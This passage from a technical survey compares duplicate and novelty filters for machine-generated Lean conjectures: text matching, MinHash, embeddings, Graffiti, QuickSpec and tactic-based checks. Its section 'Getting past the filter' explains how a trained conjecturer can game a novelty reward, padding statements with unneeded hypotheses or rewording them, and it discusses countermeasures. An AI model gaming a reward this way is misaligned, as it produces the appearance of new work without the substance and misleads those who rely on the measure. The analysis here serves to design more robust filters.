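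When there is only one target, the criterion is uninformative before the first proof because the target's pass rate stays at zero. A designer can track success on the hardest variants instead, but solving those may never lead to a proof of the target. SGS avoids part of this problem because it generates conjectures for thousands of targets, so some targets are always close to being solved.

When a conjecturer has no target, whether close variants seem useful depends on which templates the designer holds out. Extensive practice on inequalities may look useful if the held-out set is olympiad algebra, but not if it is topology. A conjecturer meant to explore mathematics in general has no obvious held-out set, and a poorly chosen one would penalise it for developing a subject the set leaves out.

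## Removing duplicates by text and by embedding

A novelty filter compares the wording of a new conjecture with that of stored ones and discards the conjecture if it is too close to any of them. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas finding out whether a variant is useful takes a training run. The filters in this section use only the statements and never search for a proof.

### Exact matches and canonical forms

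The simplest filter keeps a list of all statements so far and rejects exact repeats. Dong and Ma clean their prover's training data this way. Exact matching never discards a new statement, but it misses duplicates that differ only in the name of a variable.

*daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes the training data for a Lean prover, uses a slightly looser comparison to find test problems that have leaked into that data. The program removes comments, proofs and theorem labels and standardises the characters before comparing statements. A match counts automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens (words or symbols) and 80 characters, because short, generic statements can coincide by chance. The search found overlaps with 29 of 2,137 test problems.

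Renaming of variables is easy to undo. If a program numbers the variables in the order in which the statement introduces them, `(x y : ℝ)` and `(a b : ℝ)` become the same text. Reordering of hypotheses is harder to undo, because the program needs fixed variable names to sort the hypotheses, but the numbering that gives it those names depends on the order of the hypotheses.

Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search*, avoid this circularity by comparing graphs instead of text. Two of their example statements both mean that a divisor of a positive number is no larger than the number:

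`∀ m n : ℕ, 0 < n → m ∣ n → m ≤ n`

`∀ n m : ℕ, (∃ k, n = m * k) ∧ 0 < n → m ≤ n`

1. The program replaces m ∣ n ("m divides n") with its definition, that n = m · k for some k.
2. It splits hypotheses joined by "and" into separate ones, and turns "there is a k" into a variable k with its own hypothesis.
3. It draws a graph in which each hypothesis points to the variables it mentions.
4. It computes a summary of each graph that doesn't depend on names or order, and compares in full only the graphs whose summaries agree. The comparison also ignores which side of an equation comes first.

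For each match, the program builds a proof that the two statements are equivalent, and Lean's kernel checks it. The proof uses neither theorem, so it avoids the problem that any two proved statements imply each other.

The program took about half an hour on an eight-core server to process 286,264 statements, mostly from Mathlib. It found 7,525 groups of duplicates, and keeping one statement from each group would remove 8,309 statements, or 2.9% of the total. Many of these duplicates are deliberate, such as a second name for the same theorem. Leßmann and colleagues count 873 surplus theorems, about 0.3% of the collection, that have independent proofs and weren't automatically labelled as deliberate.

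Mathlib already has a simpler check, which ignores variable names and sorts the hypotheses. The new program found 1,742 pairs with independent proofs. The simpler check misses 1,020 of them, and more than half of those differ mainly in the direction in which an equation or similar relation is written. The new program doesn't apply De Morgan's laws, so it treats "not (P and Q)" and "not P or not Q" as different, and it doesn't unfold most definitions.

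### Blanking out the constants

Canonical forms keep every constant, so 2 + 0 = 2 and 3 + 0 = 3 remain different statements. A syntax tree represents a statement with the outermost operation at the top and its parts as branches below. Replacing each number in the tree with a blank shows which statements share a template. For example, (1 + x)^(3n) ≥ 1 + x^n and (1 + x)^(4n) ≥ 1 + x^n have the same blanked tree. A program can count how many conjectures share each blanked tree in a single pass, whereas anti-unification has to compare statements with each other.

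Blanking can merge statements that are mathematically very different. The equation x² + y² = z² has solutions in positive whole numbers and x³ + y³ = z³ has none, but their blanked trees are identical. Blanking can also fail to group statements that share a template, because each extra claim joined by "or" changes the tree. The long conclusions that came to dominate in SGS without the Guide could therefore count as many different templates.

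In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to proofs. They strip names and constants from the tactics to leave a skeleton, and discard a training example if its skeleton is nearly identical to that of a test problem's proof. This can catch repetition that isn't visible in the statements. But a proof by a single powerful tactic has almost no skeleton, so unrelated easy theorems will match.

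A graded comparison counts how many changes separate two trees. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ASSESS*, compute the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one tree into the other, and define

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (size of the larger tree).

Changing a union into an intersection relabels a single node, so in a tree with 20 nodes the similarity is still 0.95.

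### Shared runs of tokens

Most text filters compare short runs of tokens instead of whole statements. A run of n consecutive tokens is called an n-gram. If S and T are the sets of n-grams in two statements, their Jaccard similarity is

J = (n-grams in both S and T) / (n-grams in S or T or both).

Take the theorem that the union of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open:

`(hA : AlphaOpen A) (hB : AlphaOpen B) : AlphaOpen (A ∪ B)`

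Counting each name, bracket and symbol as a token gives 19 tokens and 17 different 3-grams. The table compares it with three altered versions.

| Change | 3-grams in both | 3-grams in either | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B renamed to U and V, and hA and hB to hU and hV | 2 | 32 | 0.06 |
| ∪ changed to ∩ | 14 | 20 | 0.70 |
| irrelevant hypothesis `(h : 0 < 1)` added at the front | 17 | 24 | 0.71 |

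The first version is the same theorem and gets the lowest score. The second is also true, but its proof needs an idea that the union theorem's doesn't. Using canonical variable names raises the first version's score to 1 and leaves the second's at 0.70. No threshold can then separate the last two rows correctly, because the padded copy scores almost the same as the new theorem.

The similarity score also depends on the statement's length. Changing one token in the middle of a statement usually replaces three 3-grams, so if the statement has m 3-grams, its similarity to the original is (m − 3)/(m + 3). This is 0.70 for m = 17 and 0.94 for m = 100. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept a short theorem that differs from another by one token, but reject a long one with the same change as a duplicate.

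Leang and colleagues use a much stricter rule to keep test problems out of their training data. They discard any example that shares even one Lean 5-gram with a test problem. If brackets and colons count as tokens, `(x : ℝ)` is a 5-gram. Discarding too much may be acceptable when the aim is to protect a test, but a novelty filter with this rule would soon reject nearly every conjecture about a real number x.

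Liu and colleagues tested several comparisons on pairs of Lean statements, each consisting of a trusted translation of a problem and a model's attempt. Experts had marked whether the two were equivalent. The published precision and recall imply these rates for the 831 pairs from competition problems:

| Comparison | Equivalent pairs matched | Non-equivalent pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text apart from spaces | 9% | 0% |
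| Definitional equality | 33% | 3% |
| BLEU, a score based on shared n-grams | 74% | 45% |
| Tree edit distance | 72% | 37% |
| Tree edit distance with rewriting | 69% | 27% |

The method in the last row first uses Lean tactics to rewrite the two statements towards each other. This lowers the number of false matches, but it still wrongly matches one in four non-equivalent pairs, which is a lot. The test also overstates how well the last three methods perform, because Liu and colleagues chose each threshold on the same pairs. About 74% of the pairs are equivalent, so calling every pair equivalent would be right more often than the best of the five methods, which is right 70% of the time. These are difficult cases, since a wrong translation usually resembles the right one, but a conjecturer that edits existing theorems produces many such pairs.

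### MinHash and banding

A million statements form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash finds the pairs likely to have high Jaccard similarity without comparing every pair.

1. A hash function assigns a random-looking number to every n-gram. For each statement, the program keeps only the smallest number.
2. It repeats this with other hash functions, for example 100 in total, so that each statement gets a signature of 100 numbers.
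3. It splits each signature into b bands of r numbers, such as 20 bands of 5.
4. Two statements become candidates for a full comparison if they agree on every number in at least one band.

The method works because two statements get the same smallest number with probability J. Among all the n-grams in either statement, each is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minima agree exactly when that n-gram is in both. The statements therefore agree on a whole band with probability J^r, and on at least one band with probability

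1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

With r = 5 and b = 20, this is about 0.9996 for J = 0.8 and 0.19 for J = 0.4. The table compares this choice with two from real datasets.

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 32 bands of 4 | 11 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 56% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 99% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | over 99.99% | 71% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

Longer bands make accidental matches rarer, and more bands make it less likely that a real match is missed. *MegaMath* (2025), a large collection of mathematical text, uses 11 bands of 10, partly because of limits on computing power. A Lean dataset uses the 32 bands of 4. There, a later comparison checks every candidate, so a false match does little harm.

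MinHash makes the same mistakes as Jaccard similarity. With 20 bands of 5 hashes and no canonical names, the renamed copy of the union theorem would become a candidate duplicate about once in 52,000 tries, while the intersection theorem would become one 97% of the time.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

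cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A filter embeds each new conjecture, finds the closest stored one and rejects the conjecture if the cosine exceeds a threshold. The threshold is essential because there is always a closest statement. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of automatic novelty checks for theorems, reports that a search without one returned a match for all 18 queries that reached it, which says nothing about whether any of the matches was real.

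*Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) applies a threshold of 0.90 to problems in ordinary language before translating them into Lean. Leang and colleagues use 0.75 for the easy problems in their training data. They chose this value with a small test to balance wrongly removed problems against missed duplicates. Dong and Ma use embeddings to reweight their conjecturer's training data instead of rejecting anything.

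Such thresholds don't carry over from one model or collection to another. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large component. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Embeddings of statements from one area of mathematics also share a large component. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *ProofEvolve* that the cosines between competition-style theorems fell in a narrow band, so they subtract the average vector before searching for related theorems.

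Which pairs a program compares can matter as much as the threshold. Leang and colleagues split their problems into chunks of 5,000, with 100 problems shared between neighbouring chunks, and look for duplicates only within each chunk. They argue that the overlap catches duplicates on either side of a boundary, but two copies in distant chunks are never compared. In a randomly ordered pool of 100,000 problems, only about 5% of pairs would share a chunk.

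### What embeddings recognise

Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, tested whether embeddings reflect a statement's mathematical meaning or its vocabulary. They collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements in ordinary language, with the two statements in each pair coming from different fields. One pair defines the identity map in terms of sets and in terms of category theory. For each of the 540 statements, they ranked the others by embedding similarity. The best existing model ranked the equivalent statement first only 25% of the time, and the statements mostly clustered by field.

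Training on Mathlib theorems helped somewhat. Ye, Rao and colleagues taught two models to place a theorem's Lean form close to its description in words, and the better one ranked the equivalent statement first 28.9% of the time. The test is deliberately hard because the pairs were edited to look less alike. A conjecturer that varies one theorem usually stays within one field.

The results were better for finding the Lean version of a description. On 3,729 pairs of descriptions and Lean statements from formalisation projects, the best existing model ranked the right statement first 64% of the time and among the top ten 96% of the time. An embedding can therefore produce a good shortlist of possible duplicates, but it is much less reliable for deciding which of them are duplicates.

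Statements with high similarity scores can also differ in decisive ways. In *TheoremGraph* (2026), which matches theorems in papers with theorems in Lean, an expert rejected a pair with a similarity of 0.844 because one inequality was strict and the other was not. None of these tests compares two Lean statements with each other, so they are indirect evidence about filters for conjectures.

### Removing duplicates from Lean Workbook

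Ye, Guan and colleagues describe in detail how they applied a text filter to 20,554 theorems from Lean Workbook, a collection of competition-style problems translated into Lean. Lean had accepted a proof of each theorem.

MinHash with 32 bands of 4 rows reduced about 211 million possible pairs to 2.4 million candidates. A candidate pair counted as a duplicate if the two statements were identical after renaming variables, or if the n-gram Jaccard similarity of the statements or of their descriptions in words exceeded 0.8. Slightly less similar statements also counted if they used almost the same set of symbols. Only 26,330 candidates, about 1%, were duplicates by these criteria.

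The program then linked matching theorems into clusters, the largest with 106 members, and kept one theorem from each. This removed 9,586 theorems, or 46.6% of the collection. Nearly three quarters of the removed theorems differed from another theorem only in variable names. The corresponding share in the mostly human-written Lean libraries was 2.9%, even though Leßmann and colleagues' program recognises more kinds of rewording.

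Ye, Guan and colleagues switched off embeddings for this step because chains of matches joined distinct theorems into one cluster. Looser comparisons produce longer chains.

Many closely related theorems still passed the filter. Ye, Guan and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the remaining theorems as a test set and used most of the rest to build a library of proved theorems. Five language models then compared each test theorem with its 64 nearest neighbours in the library. At least two of the five models flagged each of 256 theorems (25.6%). The models' instructions counted a change of constants as a near-duplicate, so some of these theorems probably shared a template with a neighbour, which the text filter had no rule to detect. The models could also flag a theorem if a neighbour's proof would work for it with little change. All five were Claude models and may make the same mistakes, but the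 result suggests that removing almost half of a dataset can still leave much repetition.

### Rejected variants still use up samples

A filter cleans the training data, but it doesn't by itself change what the conjecturer generates. If the filter rejects 90% of the output as variants, the system has to sample 10,000 conjectures to get 1,000 new ones. If the reward is assigned before the filter runs, training makes the rejected pattern even more common.

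Dong and Ma's system generated about 64 proofs for every conjecture, counting proofs of existing statements, so filtering out a near-duplicate before the prover attempts it saves most of the compute it would otherwise use.

Leaving rejected items out of the generator's training data may not be enough either. Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search*, study a loop in which a language model writes programs that define neural networks. The system tests each design, adds it to the corpus if it is accurate enough and has a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.90 to everything already there, and then retrains the model on the corpus. For one of the three models they used, the similarity filter admitted only about 8.6% of the designs that had passed the other checks. Although the model never trains on the rejected copies, it does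 train on the originals they resemble, and nothing penalises it for writing another copy.

Rejection can change the generator's behaviour if it lowers the reward. At the start of SGS, only 51.5% of the conjecturer's outputs were formatted so that the system could extract a statement. Bailey and colleagues did not correct this separately because training the conjecturer raised the share. The Guide had 54.7% of its outputs in the right format, but it gets no training during self-play, so they trained it beforehand on 2,048 examples. If near-duplicates receive no reward, training should likewise lead the conjecturer to write fewer of them, provided it produces enough new conjectures to reinforce.

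### Getting past the filter

Once the reward depends on passing the filter, training also favours edits that change the text without changing the mathematics. Adding `(h : 0 < 1)` to the union theorem lowers its similarity to the original from 1 to 0.71, enough to pass a threshold of 0.8. Giving variables canonical names and sorting the hypotheses doesn't remove the extra hypothesis. Minimo produced similar variants of 0 = 0 with unneeded assumptions, even without a novelty reward.

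A program can delete every hypothesis that the accepted proof doesn't use and then compare the shortened statements. The Guide in SGS instead discourages padding by giving lower scores to conjectures with unneeded assumptions. Dong and Ma use a cruder rule, dividing the length of a conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement and dropping the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratio. Padding lengthens the statement but usually not the proof, so it makes a conjecture more likely to be dropped.

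Rewording is harder to prevent. If a canonical form ignores a law of logic, the conjecturer can use that law to rewrite an old conjecture so that it passes as new. De Morgan's laws would work this way against the program of Leßmann and colleagues. Embeddings are less sensitive to logical form, but they respond to vocabulary. A theorem about vector spaces could look new when restated in terms of modules, a more general kind of algebraic structure, because the embeddings tested by Ye, Rao and colleagues separate those two fields.

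### A theorem about novelty filters

Adhikari and colleagues also prove that their filter prevents one extreme form of collapse, in which the model's probability for a single design approaches 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The corpus contains n designs, all different, with n at least 2.
- Retraining finds the best fit to the corpus that the model can represent, meaning the smallest KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the n designs to the model's own distribution.
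- That smallest divergence, K, is finite.

No design can then have a probability above 1 − δ, where δ = exp(−K·n).

The proof uses the fact that K is an average over the corpus. If the model gave some design a probability close to zero, that design alone would make the average very large. Each design must therefore have at least some minimum probability δ, so if there are two or more designs, none can have a probability of 1.

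The bound weakens as the corpus grows because one of n designs can fit up to n times worse than the average. For K = 1, the formula gives δ = 0.14 with two designs and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with a hundred. Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds at every finite stage but not uniformly over time.

The proof also leaves out a log n term, which makes the formula for δ wrong. If the model reproduces a corpus of two designs perfectly, K is 0 and the formula gives δ = 1, so each design would need a probability of at least 1, which is impossible. The correct value, δ = exp(−n(K + log n)), is smaller but still positive, so the conclusion holds.

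A different argument avoids the decay if K stays bounded. For large n, the total probability of all the designs except the most probable one must be at least about e^(−K), or 37% for K = 1. For whole programs, however, K can be far larger. A model that has not memorised the corpus might have a loss of 0.25 per token, or 50 over 200 tokens. With 1,000 designs, K would then be about 43, and even this better bound would guarantee almost nothing.

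The proof needs only two different designs, so it doesn't depend on the filter's threshold. An exact-match filter would also meet this requirement, as would the human-written designs that Adhikari and colleagues keep in the training data anyway.

The theorem also doesn't cover collapse onto a template. Adhikari and colleagues warn that the filter does not prevent convergence to a narrow class of designs. The statements 2 + 0 = 2 and 4,817 + 0 = 4,817 have five distinct 3-grams between them and share one, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.2, below the filter's limit of 0.90. A conjecturer could spread its output evenly over thousands of statements of this form and pass the filter every time, without making any single one likely.

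## Asking a prover whether a conjecture is new

Text filters accept 2 + 0 = 2, 3 + 0 = 3 and similar equations because they don't use the fact that n + 0 = n implies them all. A filter can instead use deduction to test whether a new conjecture follows from the ones already stored. Programs did this long before language models wrote conjectures, some with numerical examples and others with algebra.

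### Bounds that have to beat earlier bounds

Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote the program Graffiti in the mid-1980s to make conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Graffiti compared numerical properties of stored graphs and proposed inequalities that held for all of them. It soon produced far too many conjectures. DeLaVina reports in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* that a rerun of an early version called Forever generated 374 in about an hour.

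Fajtlowicz's remedy, the Dalmatian heuristic, collects bounds on a single quantity. A new lower bound has to pass two tests:

- Truth: it holds for every stored object.
- Significance: for at least one stored object, it gives a higher value than every bound already on the list.

The program then removes any older bound that is no longer the best one for any object.

Larson and Van Cleemput (2015), in *Automated Conjecturing I*, work through an example with lower bounds for π(x), the number of primes up to x. The stored objects are 5 and 16, with π(5) = 3 and π(16) = 6. These are the main steps, counting each prime factor once:

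| Candidate lower bound | Value at 5 | Value at 16 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum of digits | 5 | 7 | rejected as false |
| number of prime factors | 1 | 1 | kept |
| number of divisors | 2 | 5 | kept, replaces the bound above |
| (number of prime factors)² | 1 | 1 | rejected, true but not sharper anywhere |
| prime factors + divisors | 3 | 6 | kept, replaces the number of divisors |

The last bound is exact for both objects, so no further bound can be significant and the program stops.

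That bound is false in general. At x = 2 it gives 1 + 2 = 3, but π(2) = 1. The number of divisors fails there too. The number of prime factors is a correct bound for every x, because each prime factor of x is a prime no larger than x. Graffiti kept replaced bounds in a separate list in case a counterexample later refuted their replacements.

The significance test needs no search for a proof. A single object at which the new bound is sharper shows that the old bounds alone don't imply it. The test also keeps the number of bounds from exceeding the number of objects, because each surviving bound must be the best one for some object. DeLaVina ran a later program with the same heuristic on about 200 graphs for about 70 hours and ended with 16 accepted conjectures. Larson and Van Cleemput can also start the list with known theorems, so that a new conjecture has to improve on them for at least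 one object.

A bound can pass both tests and still be worthless. One of Larson and Van Cleemput's conjectures is that the absolute value of a matrix's determinant is at least minus the matrix's rank. This is trivially true because neither an absolute value nor a rank is ever negative, but it was the best bound for some stored matrix when the program made the conjecture.

Near-copies can also pass. A run that used 49 whole numbers left 25 upper bounds for π(x). Two of them are 2(x + 1)/b and 2(q − 1)/b, where b is the number of binary digits of x and q is the next prime after x. The second is smaller when x + 1 is prime, and the first is smaller when neither x + 1 nor x + 2 is. Each is therefore the smaller bound for some x, although they share a template and hardly differ.

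The heuristic also works only for bounds on numbers. Larson and Van Cleemput note that topological spaces in general have no obvious numerical properties, so the heuristic could not compare the theorems about semi-open sets.

### Equations that follow by rewriting

QuickSpec, which Johansson and Smallbone (2021) describe in *Conjectures, Tests and Proofs*, finds equations about a given set of functions. It builds expressions, starting with the shortest, evaluates them on random inputs, and conjectures that two expressions are equal if their values always agree.

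Suppose a conjecture generator has already found x + 0 = x. It can then use this law as a rewriting rule that replaces any expression of the form t + 0 with t.

1. The candidate 3 + 0 = 3 becomes 3 = 3, so it adds nothing.
2. The candidate (x + 0) + y = x + y becomes x + y = x + y, so it adds nothing either.
3. The candidate x + y = y + x doesn't change. The rule doesn't prove it, so it stays.

In practice QuickSpec never builds the first two candidates, because it skips every expression that a known law can simplify. One general law therefore eliminates its whole template of special cases if QuickSpec finds the law first. This is likely because QuickSpec works from short expressions to long ones.

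Slides from Erlang Factory, a programming conference, describe an early version of QuickSpec run on a small library of operations on heaps, a type of data structure. QuickSpec generated 5,392 expressions, and testing them produced 1,739 valid equations. Pruning reduced these to the 27 that the program printed.

The few equations that remain can be useful. Johansson and Smallbone ran the automated prover Vampire on 50 theorems that need induction, and it proved seven. They then had QuickSpec generate conjectures about the functions in each theorem and let Vampire use those it could prove. With these added, Vampire proved 25.

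QuickSpec still prints some redundant laws. It prints 23 laws for addition, multiplication and greatest common divisors of natural numbers. The eighth, x(y + y) = y(x + x), follows from the tenth, x·y + x·z = x(y + z), and x·y = y·x. QuickSpec found the shorter law first and did not remove it after finding the tenth.

The 21st law, gcd(x + x, y + y) = gcd(x, y) + gcd(x, y), follows from laws already on the list. One can write x + x as (1 + 1)·x, do the same for y, and take the common factor out of the gcd. But this derivation includes an expression with 11 symbols, and QuickSpec's default limit is seven on each side, which is probably why it missed the derivation.

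Later tools check redundancy more thoroughly by storing together all expressions known to be equal. *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (2021) reports that one of them, TheSy, typically found fewer, more powerful laws than earlier tools. Large libraries are a harder problem. Johansson and Smallbone say QuickSpec's search becomes intractable for libraries of 30 or more functions, and Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions.

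### Filtering with exact? and aesop

LeanConjecturer, the system of Onda and colleagues, starts from existing Mathlib files and leaves the deduction to Lean's own tactics. OpenAI's o3 model reads a file and writes new statements without proofs. Each statement then goes through three checks:

1. Lean has to accept it as a well-formed statement.
2. The tactic `exact?` must fail to prove it. This tactic looks for a single available theorem that gives the goal once its variables are filled in and its hypotheses matched with those at hand.
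3. The tactic `aesop` must fail to prove it. This is a general-purpose search that combines simplification with a stock of standard rules.

For the second check, the available theorems include the theorems in Mathlib and the conjectures that have already passed. The system enters these conjectures as theorems with a placeholder instead of a proof, so `exact?` can cite them.

This check handles the cases that the text filters got wrong. If the theorem about unions of alpha-open sets is in the list, `exact?` would reject a copy with renamed variables, because the old theorem applies directly, and a copy padded with the hypothesis 0 < 1, because the old theorem doesn't need it. It would not reject the theorem about intersections, because the union theorem doesn't prove it. The check also rejects special cases of a stored statement but accepts a real generalisation. Unlike Graffiti, LeanConjecturer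 doesn't then remove the stored special cases that the generalisation makes redundant.

Onda and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds on each of 40 Mathlib files:

| Stage | Conjectures left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 12,289 | – |
| Well-formed | 10,950 | 1,339 |
| Not proved by `exact?` | 4,130 | 6,820 |
| Not proved by `aesop` | 3,776 | 354 |

The novelty check removed 62% of the well-formed statements, and the triviality check removed 9% of the rest. The high rate of repetition is unsurprising, because the prompt asks for as many theorems as possible that are similar to the given ones, with "slight variations". For a Mathlib file containing a single theorem, the model wrote one conjecture when the prompt did not ask for as many as possible and 412 when it did. Of those 412, 108 were well-formed and not provable by `aesop`.

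For 25 of the 40 files, the system was still finding conjectures that passed when it reached the 15-round limit. Onda and colleagues take this as a sign that more rounds would yield more material. It could equally mean that the filter lets through an endless supply of variants.

The list of earlier conjectures also affected what the model wrote. When the prompt contained only proved theorems, the model tended to repeat their patterns. Its output was more varied and sometimes unexpected when the prompt contained all earlier conjectures.

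### False statements pass

Both tactics can only show that a statement is provable, so a false conjecture normally passes both checks. Onda and colleagues state that the 3,776 remaining conjectures may include false ones.

Since the filter can cite conjectures that nobody has proved, a false one can also eliminate a true one. Suppose the list contains the false statement that the intersection of two semi-open sets is semi-open. The model then proposes a correct version:

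`theorem inter_open (hA : SemiOpen A) (hB : SemiOpen B) (h : IsOpen A) : SemiOpen (A ∩ B)`

This is true because the extra hypothesis that A is open rules out the counterexamples. But `exact?` can prove it from the false statement by ignoring that hypothesis, so the filter discards it as old.

A stronger prover would make this problem worse, because it could derive a contradiction from a single false conjecture in the list and then prove anything, which could make every later conjecture look redundant. Allowing only one citation mostly prevents this.

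### Adding only proved theorems

Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this problem with the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, described in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*. A model proposes conjectures, and `exact?` checks them against Mathlib, the theorems found so far and the other new conjectures. The model then has up to 16 tries at proving each conjecture that passes, with Lean's error messages as feedback. Only proved theorems enter the library, which forms part of the prompt in later rounds. A false conjecture can still block others in its own batch, but not in later ones. The model, again o3, gets no further training, so any improvement comes from the examples in its prompt.

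Kasaura and colleagues renamed semi-open, alpha-open and pre-open sets P1, P2 and P3 so that the model could not rely on what it had read about them. The target theorem was that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. To check whether a run had discovered it, they added it to the end of the run's library and called `exact?`, which also finds reworded or stronger versions.

For comparison, a simpler loop had the model write each statement and its proof together. Both loops had the same token budget in each of 20 runs.

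| | Separate conjecturing and proving | Statement and proof together |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems per run, on average | 106 | 328 |
| Runs that found the target | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The reported p-value for the difference in successful runs is 0.024, but that is one-sided. The two-sided value is 0.047, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

A short calculation explains why the simpler loop finds more theorems but easier ones. Let s(T) be the probability that the model proposes theorem T, and r(T) the probability that one attempt at a proof succeeds. Ignoring the effect of the growing library, T turns up with a frequency proportional to

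s(T) · r(T)

in the simpler loop, and to

s(T) · (1 − (1 − r(T))^N)

if the model gets N attempts at each statement. Take an easy theorem with r = 0.9 and a hard one with r = 0.05 that the model proposes equally often. The simpler loop produces the easy one 18 times as often as the hard one. With N = 16 the ratio falls to about 1.8, because the hard theorem now succeeds 56% of the time.

Repeated attempts thus counteract one pressure towards easy theorems, but they don't correct a lopsided s(T). If a model mostly proposes statements from one template, most of the theorems it proves will still follow that template. Kasaura and colleagues found that proofs were longer with separate proving, but they did not compare the variety of the statements.

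The library also helped the model prove theorems. With the earlier theorems in its prompt, the model re-proved 2,106 of the 2,123 theorems it had found (99%). With only the definitions, it re-proved 1,935 (91%). It proved the target theorem in 7 of 80 attempts with a library and in none of 80 without one. The libraries came from the five runs that had already found the target, so the success rate with a typical library would probably be lower.

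The published proof of the target doesn't cite any of the generated theorems. Instead, the model seems to have learned proof techniques from them. A theorem can therefore be useful in the prompt even if no later proof depends on it, and a filter that tests only whether one statement follows from another would miss this.

### Six tactics in AViD

AViD, the system presented in *Beyond Correctness*, translates the theorems of a mathematical paper into Lean and tries to judge whether they are new. Its triviality test uses six tactics instead of `aesop` alone. It runs `decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega` and `tauto` for up to 10 seconds each, and `aesop` for up to 30. If any of them proves the statement, AViD calls it trivial.

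The verdicts were as expected on 22 of 24 test statements, and the other two had no clear expected answer. For example, the tactics proved 2 + 2 = 4 and n ≤ n + 1, but not the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², which needs induction. The test set is small and was written by the paper's author.

In the version of Mathlib that AViD uses, `norm_num` can prove by itself that √2 is irrational. To stop this classic theorem from counting as trivial, AViD doesn't run `norm_num` on any statement containing the word "Irrational". A person had to notice that the tactic had become too strong for the triviality check and add this exception.

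### Comparing what two proofs cite

AViD's other deductive tool compares proofs instead of statements. Let P(A) be the set of premises of proof A, meaning the theorems and definitions it uses. The distance between two proofs is

d(A, B) = 1 − |P(A) ∩ P(B)| / |P(A) ∪ P(B)|.

This is one minus the Jaccard similarity, applied to premises instead of runs of tokens. It is 0 if the proofs use the same premises and 1 if they have none in common. Before computing it, AViD discards Lean's basic machinery and anything that already appears in the statement. Otherwise, shared basic facts would make nearly all proofs look alike. For example, a study of Mathlib's dependencies counted 69,580 citations of the fact that everything equals itself.

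The author labelled five pairs of proofs by hand before measuring them:

| Pair | Label | Shared premises | Premises in either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 is irrational, one proof against itself | identical | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Infinitely many primes, Euclid's proof and Euler's | same proof in disguise | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| √2 is irrational, two proofs | different | 5 | 18 | 0.72 |
| Gauss's formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, two proofs | different | 0 | 6 | 1 |
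| A proof about primes and one about √2 | unrelated | 0 | 10 | 1 |

AViD counts two proofs as different if the distance between them exceeds 0.5, which agrees with all five labels. But any threshold from 0.5 up to just below 0.72 would also agree with them, and the lower end of that range depends entirely on the pair about primes.

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by constructing a number that none of the known primes divides, while Euler used an infinite sum. In Lean, both proofs became a call to the same library theorem, `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, which already states the result. After filtering, only two premises were left, one of them shared. One more unshared premise would have raised the distance to 0.67 and reversed the verdict. Because the measure compares formal proofs, it can miss the difference between two ideas when the library already contains the result.

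Even so, premise sets could help with templates, because they reveal a similarity that `exact?` misses. Onda and colleagues' published proofs about unions of semi-open sets and unions of alpha-open sets cite the same four library theorems, so the distance between them is 0 if only cited theorems count. Kasaura and colleagues' published proof about intersections of alpha-open sets cites none of these four, so its distance from either union proof is 1, although the text filter had rated the union and intersection statements as closely related.

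AViD has not used the measure in this way. Its tests on real papers compared only statements, not proofs. Self-play would be a more natural setting for comparing proofs, because every rewarded conjecture already comes with an accepted one. A conjecturer would also find it harder to cheat, since the prover chooses the premises. However, two proofs of the same theorem can be far apart, as the √2 pair shows, so a large distance is weak evidence that a conjecture is new.

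### What the verdict depends on

All these filters depend on how a statement is written. The verified theorems from LeanConjecturer include one stating that the empty set is semi-open. Its proof is a single simplification once Lean unfolds the definition of "semi-open", and it presumably passed because neither `exact?` nor `aesop` unfolds a new definition by itself. In AViD, `aesop` ran for more than ten times its time limit on a complicated wording of the statement that the sum of four even numbers is even, but quickly proved a later, simpler wording.

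The time limits and the choice of tactics are also arbitrary. *Hipster* (2014), which connects QuickSpec to Isabelle, sets such limits largely by experience, and its developers expect different tactics to suit different areas of mathematics. The checks can also take a lot of processor time. AViD allows up to 80 seconds for its six tactics and another 15 for `exact?`, and a conjecture passes only if all of them fail. At that rate, one round of SGS, with a conjecture for each of its 3,323 targets, could take up to 88 hours of processor time, although many processors could share the work.

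A more basic weakness is that `exact?` takes only one step. Take the theorem 2xy ≤ x² + y² and add a constant:

2xy ≤ x² + y² + 1, 2xy ≤ x² + y² + 2, 2xy ≤ x² + y² + 3, …

Proving any of these from the original theorem requires a second fact, that adding a positive number to the larger side keeps the inequality true. Proving each from the one before it also takes two steps. Even with a thousand of them in the list, `exact?` would accept the next one as new. A tactic for polynomial inequalities would remove this family, but in general a filter that allows k steps accepts every member of a template whose members are k + 1 steps apart. Rewarding a conjecturer for passing the filter encourages it to find such a template.

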